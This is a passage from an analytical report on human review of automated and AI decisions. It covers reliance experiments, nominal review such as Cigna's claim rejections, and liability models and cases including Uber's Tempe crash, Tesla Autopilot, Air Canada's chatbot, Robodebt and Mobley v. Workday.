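- Standard pay was 6p for each correct answer.
- With the fixed bonus, they earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had worked it out themselves.
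- With the changing bonus, they earned 3p for a correct answer and another 6p for working it out themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Changing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
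| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, even on photographs where the AI was better than people. On those photographs, participants on standard pay accepted 73% of its answers, compared with 30% under the fixed bonus and 52% under the changing one.

Some participants also gamed the fixed bonus by choosing to "solve" a photograph, then entering the AI's answer and collecting the extra 3p. After choosing to solve a photograph, those on the fixed bonus matched the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% for those on standard pay. Matching answers do not prove copying, since two correct answers always match, but some participants admitted that they had agreed with the AI and chosen to solve the photograph for the money. An office that rewarded signs of independent work, such as a longer note on the file, could expect the same behaviour.

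The evidence that the changing bonus improved decisions is weak. The overall gain was one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, so the reported statistical significance depends on how the researchers weighted the participants. People on the changing bonus also worked more slowly. They gave roughly 15 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by the number of photographs completed), compared with 16 on standard pay and 17 with the fixed bonus. A department with a backlog might get fewer correct decisions a day if its officers thought harder about each one.

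### Police officers and insurance doctors

Officials bring their own opinions to a case, while students classifying photographs mostly do not. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

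Such officers could stop some bad advice, but they would rarely use good advice to correct their own mistakes. They might also approve a wrong recommendation because it fits a prejudice. In experiments with predictions of teachers' performance, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Process accountability might help, because an officer who has to write down her reasons cannot easily cite a prejudice.

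At work, people may not have time to form any opinion of a case. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, productivity targets and lack of time push people towards routinely accepting the machine's output instead of scrutinizing it.

The best-known example is the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses on Cigna's list, and doctors signed the rejections in batches.

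Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. This answers the charge that the system kept patients from seeing a doctor, but a patient whose claim Cigna rejected could still face the bill. Cigna's reply also does not show that its doctors examined the claims. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if ProPublica's average is right, most of the doctors' work on these claims was nominal review, meaning approval that is formally required but involves little or no examination.

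A high approval rate would have been weaker evidence. For example, users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests, but most of those requests may deserve approval.

### When following the machine is safer

Accountability can also make a reviewer more obedient. Barot points out that if an organisation attributes responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, the person involved may think they will be worse off if they depart from its recommendation. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about people held accountable for following a procedure. Conforming to standard practice protects them, because they can later say they did everything expected of them.

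Suppose an officer has read a file and thinks there is a 70% chance that the software's refusal is wrong. If she follows the software and is wrong, her manager blames the software and she loses two points. If she overrules it and is wrong, she has to explain why she thought she knew better and loses ten.

- Following the software costs her 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points on average.
- Overruling it costs her 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

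The reviewer thinks the refusal is probably wrong, but she lets it stand because she would need to be more than 83% sure to overrule it. Doubling the penalties for wrongly overruling and wrongly upholding a refusal would not change this threshold, because only the ratio between them matters. Greater accountability would make her read the file more carefully, but she would still sign the refusal.

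Few experiments have tested this motive directly. The students in the flight simulator had no reason to expect gentler treatment for following the aid, so those results cannot show how common the motive is. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study of Allegheny County's child welfare staff that Green cites, gives some evidence against it. A technical fault had made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had information about the families that did not depend on the score, which an officer with only the software's summary would lack.

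A department could reduce the imbalance by asking for reasons when an officer accepts a proposal as well as when she rejects it. If it asked about every file, she would probably paste the same sentence 200 times a day. If it asked about a few files chosen at random, after she had decided them, she would have a reason to read every file.

### Testing a review with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers check is to give them proposals known to be wrong and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Skitka's experiment is a good model for a benefits office because it included both kinds of failure. The office could remove the warning from a file with a forged tenancy agreement, and attach a refusal to a file whose payslip shows that the claimant qualifies. It would have to intercept any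 letters resulting from these tests before they went out.

The planted errors should be rare and realistic. The aid in Skitka's study failed on 12% of events, six times the error rate in the rent example, and people who see that many failures may stay more alert than an officer would. Planting two errors among an officer's 200 daily files would raise the error rate she sees only from 2% to 3%. At that pace, ten officers could review 100 planted errors in a week, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points. The office should also count how often officers overturn correct proposals, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

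The same method could compare kinds of accountability. The department could randomly assign officers to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, for their reasoning, for both, or for neither, with the same workload in each group. It would need about 390 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%, and more if officers differed widely in skill. Running the test for a year would also show whether the effect fades.

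The department should tell officers that it plants errors, but not in which files. Knowing this would make them check more, because planted errors raise the chance that somebody discovers a missed mistake (the *q* in the extended model). The catch rate would then apply to officers who expect to be tested, so a department that tested for a month and stopped could not assume that its officers still caught as many errors.

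## How liability changes the degree of automation that organisations choose

A department can use planted errors to find out how well its officers check the software, but it still has to decide whether to pay for the checking. Liability affects that decision because it changes how much a mistake costs. It can lead an organisation to keep people on a task, automate it completely, or pay someone to sign decisions without reading them.

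### The price of an unreviewed mistake

In the claims office from the discussion of Wu, having a person decide a hard claim costs an average of $40 in wages plus 0.08 × $500 = $40 in mistakes, or $80 in total. If the machine improves until it gets only 10% of hard claims wrong, letting it decide costs 0.10 × $500 = $50 per claim, so the office automates these claims.

Now suppose a new law raises the cost of a mistake to $1,000 if no person reviewed the claim. The machine alone now costs $100 per claim, so the person keeps her job. But if any human signature counts as a review, the office can pay someone $2 to sign the machine's decision without reading it. A mistake then costs $500 again, and the claim costs $52.

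| Who decides | No extra penalty | Extra penalty, any signature counts as review | Extra penalty, only real review counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful person | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| The machine alone | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| The machine, with a $2 signature | $52 | $52 | $102 |

The legal test for review matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the law counts any signature as review, raising the penalty for unreviewed mistakes to $1 million would not lead an organisation to bring back a careful reviewer, because a signature on each decision would be enough to avoid the penalty.

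Real courts would probably recognise some nominal reviews and miss others. In this example, they would have to reject more than 56% of nominal reviews before the office went back to careful people. If an unreviewed mistake cost $2,000, rejecting about 19% would be enough. A heavy penalty can make up for a weak test, but only if courts sometimes check whether the person who signed actually reviewed the decision. California's rule that a manager must corroborate a machine's recommendation to dismiss someone is an attempt at a stricter test.

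Lawmakers could avoid the problem by setting the same penalty for every mistake, whether or not a person reviewed the claim. The office would then have no reason to pay for signatures. But the careful person makes only two fewer mistakes per 100 claims than the machine, so each mistake would have to cost the office more than $2,000 for the savings to cover her wages.

### Adding risk to the cost of software

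The claims office knows what its mistakes will cost, whereas a firm that is considering new software usually has to guess. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build this guess into a model of when firms replace employees. A firm replaces a person when

*C*(software) + *λR*(software) < *C*(person) + *λR*(person)

Here *C* is the direct cost of doing the work, *R* is the risk in dollars, and *λ* is how heavily the firm weighs risk. The software's risk is a weighted sum of reliability risk (errors and instability), compliance risk (legal and regulatory exposure) and reputational risk (loss of public trust). Banerjee and Singh treat accountability as part of these risks, because using software in a role where somebody has to answer for the result raises all three.

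One example is an invented professional services firm with 256 analysts. An analyst costs $94,000 a year and carries $5,000 of risk, while the software costs about $11,000 and carries $20,000 of risk. When risk is multiplied by a *λ* of 1.5 and added to cost, the totals are $101,500 for the analyst and about $41,000 for the software, so the firm replaces the analyst. The software's total is still lower when its risk is raised to $37,000 to represent a setting with much stricter rules, such as health care or defence. Its risk would have to exceed about $60,000, three times the original figure, for the firm to keep the analyst.

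The model also predicts that when legislation requires people to do a minimum share of the work, a firm will give them exactly that share if software is cheaper even after adding the cost of risk. But the model includes only how much work people do, not how well they do it, so a firm that met the minimum by paying $2 per signature would look the same as one that employed careful reviewers.

Banerjee and Singh base some of the wages and software prices in their model on published research, but they chose the risk figures for illustration, and those figures determine how close the options are in cost. They also assume that the cost of more capable software rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people, and that combining people and software brings no extra benefit. They present the model as a guide to what would minimise a firm's costs, and do not claim that firms behave this way.

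They recommend that firms work with regulators on clear liability rules, because this would lower the compliance risk of using software. In their model, clearer rules therefore lead to more automation, even if the software does not improve.

### Giving a person authority so that she keeps working

A department might want an officer to have the final say even if no law required it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives final authority to either a person or a machine. The person then decides how hard to work on finding the right answer. The side without authority can still recommend an answer, which the side with authority accepts if it has found none itself.

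An officer without the authority to decide has less reason to investigate a claim, because her findings matter only when the software has none. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". The department therefore has to choose between giving authority to software aligned with its goals and giving it to an officer, who works harder when the decision is hers.

In a simple version of the model, her chance of finding an answer is

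with authority: *b*(1 − *βE*)

without authority: *b*(1 − *E*)

*E* is the chance that the software finds the answer the department wants, and *b* is how much the officer gains from getting her own preferred answer. *β* is the share of that gain she still gets from the department's preferred answer. Since *β* is at most 1, she works at least as hard with authority as without it.

Suppose *b* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5. The department's preferred answer scores 100 points, the officer's scores 90, and an unresolved claim scores 0.

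| Chance that the software finds the answer | Average score if the officer has authority | Average score if the software has authority |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 72.0 | – |
| 20% | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 60% | 76.8 | 71.5 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 90.7 |

When the software finds the answer 60% of the time, the officer finds it in 56% of claims if she has authority and in 32% if she does not. Her extra work is worth more to the department than the software's better choices. The software should take over only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. Software that succeeds only 20% of the time can be worse than none, because it rarely helps but still gives her a reason to work less.

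Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer software that is less reliable than the best it could have. It may even choose software that recommends answers the officer dislikes, so that she works hard to avoid them. The researchers call this "antagonistic AI".

The paper contains no data and does not model liability. In the basic version of its model, the software either finds the best answer or detects that it has found nothing, so it never presents a wrong answer as the best one. Authority alone may fail to keep people alert, as it did with the students in Skitka's flight simulator. But the model explains why a liable reviewer may make little effort if the software has in effect already decided.

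### Doctors who follow the machine for protection

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) considers a doctor who wants to avoid liability when she uses diagnostic software. It first considers software that gives no reasons, which it calls an "Oracle". If the doctor rejects a correct diagnosis, she alone is liable. If she follows a wrong one, she may share the liability or escape it, because she can argue that the software's agreement shows she was not careless, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product.

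Let *p* be the chance that the software is right, and *s* the share of the damages she pays if she follows a wrong diagnosis. Following the software costs her *s*(1 − *p*) of the damages on average, and rejecting it costs her *p*. She is therefore safer following it if

*p* > *s*/(1 + *s*)

If the doctor would pay half the damages, the threshold is one-third, so she would protect herself by agreeing with the software even if she thought it had only a 40% chance of being right about a particular patient. The benefits officer in the previous section, who lost two points for wrongly following the software and ten for wrongly overruling it, faced the same choice with *s* at one-fifth.

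Wei and colleagues compare this with defensive medicine, where doctors order unnecessary tests or avoid difficult patients to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. As a remedy, they propose an "AI Colleague", software that explains its conclusions as well as another doctor would. Since the doctor could check the reasoning, she would be legally expected to do so and would be fully liable for following a bad diagnosis.

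In their model, a doctor's ability to spot mistakes depends on her diligence, the software's accuracy and the quality of the explanation. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the doctor's diligence is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she always agreed with the software, she would be liable for 100 mistakes. If she judged each case herself, she would be liable for 46 with perfect explanations, but for 163 with explanations half as good, because she would reject many correct diagnoses. With the weaker explanations, she would therefore be safer always agreeing with the software.

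These results follow from formulas that Wei and colleagues chose without data. Wei and colleagues assume that people spot mistakes more easily when software is more accurate, but people who rarely see mistakes have less reason to look for them. They also assume that checking takes the doctor no time. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

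The argument about manufacturers is more convincing. A company whose software gives doctors advice and explains it passes most of the liability to the doctor, while a company whose software decides alone bears much more of it. A company may therefore prefer to sell advice even when its software is accurate enough to decide alone.

Patients may also find it easier to sue the doctor than the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues cite a count of only 547 product liability cases in 25 European Union countries between 2000 and 2016, and attribute the low number partly to the cost of litigation. They add that European law defines a defect as a lack of safety, so lawyers could dispute whether a program that misses a tumour is defective. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility when an AI system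 caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have a legal reason to agree with the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI.

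| What participants learned about the brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to assume AI is always correct. Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

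The same team then tested whether reading the scan twice would protect the radiologist. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read a version of the brain bleed case in which the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand.

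These participants distinguished between a more and a less thorough review, which is encouraging for any law that depends on such a test. But the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so a clinic could gain legal protection from a second reading even if that reading caught no more bleeds. The protection also limits automation, because a radiologist who has to read each scan before seeing the AI's result cannot use the software to avoid that first reading.

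Grayson Baird, another member of the team, says the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI are now so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree. They can order more tests instead, which burdens patients and raises the cost of care. The radiologist would still formally make the decision, but the software would have more influence over it.

Participants in these studies judged written cases, whereas real jurors hear competing experts. AJMC (2026) notes that the second study cannot predict real verdicts. That study also did not test whether reading a scan twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

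Some legal scholars expected liability to have the opposite effect and discourage doctors from using AI. Courts usually compare a doctor's conduct with standard care, so following a program's unusual advice looks risky. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this on 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the treating doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

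When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated doctors who followed it 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, following or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability is not necessarily a barrier to medical AI. But the effects were modest, and even doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored above the middle of the scale on average.

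### Where liability has limited automation

Both sets of experiments concern software that advises a doctor. Cars offer a comparison between automation that a person must supervise and automation that she can leave alone. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake by itself for hours, but the driver must watch the road and is still legally driving. This appeals to manufacturers because they can automate most of the work while leaving much of the liability with the customer, although courts may divide it differently after a crash.

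Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022, goes further by letting the driver look away from the road, for example to watch a film. Mercedes has said it will take responsibility for a crash that the system causes while in control, though in Germany the owner's insurer would normally still compensate the victim first. The system originally worked only on approved motorways, in heavy traffic and good conditions, at up to 60 km/h, a limit Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h. When the system signals, the driver has about ten seconds to take over, which is enough to regain only basic control, according to the research Wagner cites.

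Mercedes thus gave its machine more authority than driver assistance has, but in far fewer places. Fear of liability may be one reason. International approval rules originally set the same 60 km/h limit, but since 2023 they have allowed up to 130 km/h. Mercedes chose to stay well below that, either because of liability or because the technology wasn't ready.

Although Mercedes accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot, it left the system out of the updated S-Class in 2026, reportedly because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build.

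Liability can therefore keep a person formally in charge while the machine does more and more of the work. The $2 signature in the claims office has the same result, but here the driver pays for the system and carries the risk herself.

### Where clear liability has allowed more automation

When an automated car crashes, many parties could be at fault. Wei and colleagues list the driving system, the person who should have supervised it, the smart road equipment that should have warned the car, and the car's internet provider. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with much of this problem by making a named company responsible in advance.

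Under the Act, every authorised self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car properly prompts them to. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator has its own duties. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay anyone the self-driving car injures, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

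The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car can drive itself. Otherwise, a company might sell its product as self-driving and still treat the customer as the driver after a crash. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. It is too early to know whether clear rules will lead companies to offer more automation.

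The autonomous test for diabetic eye disease that Sánchez describes has been in use for several years. American regulators authorised it in 2018 for clinics without an eye specialist. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the test's diagnoses if the clinic uses it properly. The American Medical Association also says that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses.

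Most of the family doctors who use the test can't judge an image of the retina well enough to check the result. If they were liable for it, they would have good reason to send every patient to a specialist, and the test would be of little use.

Moving liability to the software's maker can increase automation even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose a specialist examination costs a clinic $60. An automated test costs $25, and its mistakes lead to an average of $20 in damages per patient. The clinic fears a ruinous lawsuit, so it counts each dollar of expected damages as two. If the clinic is liable, it treats the test as costing $25 + $40 = $65 and sends patients to the specialist. If the maker is liable, it can spread the risk over many clinics and charge an extra $25 to cover damages and insurance. The test then costs the clinic $50, and the clinic switches to it.

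Clear liability would not help a bad test in the same way. If the test's mistakes led to $40 in damages per patient and the maker charged an extra $45, the total would be $70 and the clinic would stay with the specialist. The maker can also lower its own costs by reducing the test's mistakes, which the clinic cannot do. But nobody can tell how much of the test's use depends on the maker's promise without clinics that used the same test under a different liability rule.

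### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a private company, renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the trial as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions. The system covers about 190 drugs, which according to Fortune (2026) exclude painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

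Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. The agreement protects the company from one kind of state action, but it does not settle what happens if a prescription renewal harms a patient.

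Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI. The company told IT Brief UK that this gives the system the same level of legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of possible harm to patients, "we will take the risk". The policy shows who has agreed to pay, but it does not determine what standard of care a court would apply to software.

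Human review is supposed to decrease as evidence builds up. A doctor must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can handle that class alone. Fortune reports that Doctronic will then check a random 10% of cases. Drug Topics (2026) reports that during the first phase, the prescription carries the name of a Doctronic doctor. That signature should mean more than the $2 one, because the doctor must review the case before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.

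Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals during the first phase, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The later 10% sample would help measure such errors, but it would not include most of the patients affected.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, without review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would end in a renewal that a doctor would have refused. Doctronic had earlier said its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, though this and the 91% figure may not measure the same thing. The pilot sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review.

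Utah's rules had made full automation legally possible, but doctors were still reviewing the AI's work when those results came out. The price of the malpractice policy could eventually be one of the most useful results of the trial. If Utah required Doctronic to publish the premium before and after doctors stopped checking every renewal, other states would see how much value an insurer places on the doctors' review.

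## Who has borne responsibility when automated decisions went wrong

Insurers have to guess in advance what a machine's mistakes will cost, but court rulings, settlements and inquiries show who bore responsibility afterward. The six cases below range from a death to an overpriced air ticket, and three are still unresolved.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

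The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was moving into the car's path. When it recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake hard, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving.

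Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The car covered roughly 100 metres in those 5.6 seconds, more than enough for an attentive driver to stop. But she looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until the last second. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages.

The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to lose attention when watching a machine that rarely fails. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

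Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Vasquez fits that description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have seen the danger by looking up. But Uber had chosen to delay the car's emergency braking and to put only one operator in the car, and no trial examined those choices.

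### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury examined Tesla's choices as well as a driver's after a fatal Autopilot crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). He hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

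McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how Tesla usually blames the driver. That defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking. In the new case, the victims were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

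In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. These amounts imply total losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant and deter others, which brought the company's total to about $243 million.

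Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Without the punitive damages, it would have owed less than $60 million.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026). Tesla will owe nothing if the appeal court accepts its account of the cause, and $42.6 million if the court strikes out only the punitive damages.

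Business groups say the $243 million crash verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (*Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, Kang, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (*Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley, 2026).

### Blame when driver and car both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame when a car kills a pedestrian, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read invented cases in which each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some cases, the main driver was acting correctly and the second wrongly took over, so only the second made a mistake. In others, the main driver made a mistake and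 the second failed to step in, so both were at fault.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine, but when a person and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where the software failed to brake and Vasquez failed to watch the road.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software, and that national safety rules might regulate shared-control cars better than lawsuits would. The Florida verdict supports this only partly. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, but he may have deserved that share, since he sped through an intersection while looking for his phone. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages almost five times as large as its share of the compensation. Jurors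 hear from experts and see company documents, whereas the study's participants had only a short description.

The mock jurors in the brain bleed case were slightly more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too. This is consistent with Awad and colleagues' findings, since people can be a little more forgiving of a person when a machine also errs and still assign that person most of the blame.

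### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim.

Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. No employee had seen the conversation, so the airline had nobody like Vasquez or McGee to blame. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

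The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the same reasoning would apply to a benefits department whose chatbot wrongly told a claimant that she did not qualify.

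### Robodebt

The Australian government removed human checks from welfare debt collection under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The benefits agency compared the income claimants had reported with their tax records and demanded money back if the two did not match.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only an annual total. Unless a claimant supplied old payslips or similar evidence, the software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed A$600 a fortnight for the other half. He correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging would give him earnings of A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight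 and bill him for A$5,200 he did not owe.

Before Robodebt, officers investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week. An officer with this man's payslips would have seen the mistake at once, but the scheme left people like him to find their own payslips, sometimes years after they had left the job.

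In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully establish a debt by averaging alone. By 2021, when a judge approved a settlement, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. It agreed to refund the money it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

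In 2023 a royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme strongly criticised ministers and senior officials. Government lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but those who had already left could not be penalised. Taxpayers paid all of the compensation.

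The Robodebt software applied a fixed formula that anyone in the agency could have checked with a calculator, and people chose to keep using it. Robodebt therefore had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software. All of them turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, rather than the companies that had rejected him.

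American discrimination law applies to an employer and "any agent" of the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin (2024) ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But Workday could be the employers' agent if they had given its software the job of rejecting applicants or moving them to the interview stage. The judge thought it plausible that they had, because Mobley had received rejections in the middle of the night.

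At the hearing, the judge asked about a hypothetical supplier that deliberately sells employers a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that if the supplier could not be liable either, nobody would be.

An earlier appeals court ruling had barred lawsuits against individual managers under some of the same laws, because an employer that has to pay for discrimination will soon control its staff. Lin found that this did not protect Workday, because the plaintiff had not alleged that Workday's customers had that kind of control over its software.

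Her ruling dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but allowed the claim that its software put some groups at a disadvantage. It did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*), and more than 15,000 have done so.

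Workday argues that people make the decisions. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". In court filings of November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It asked the judge to end the collective age claim and refuse to allow a class action that could cover millions of applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

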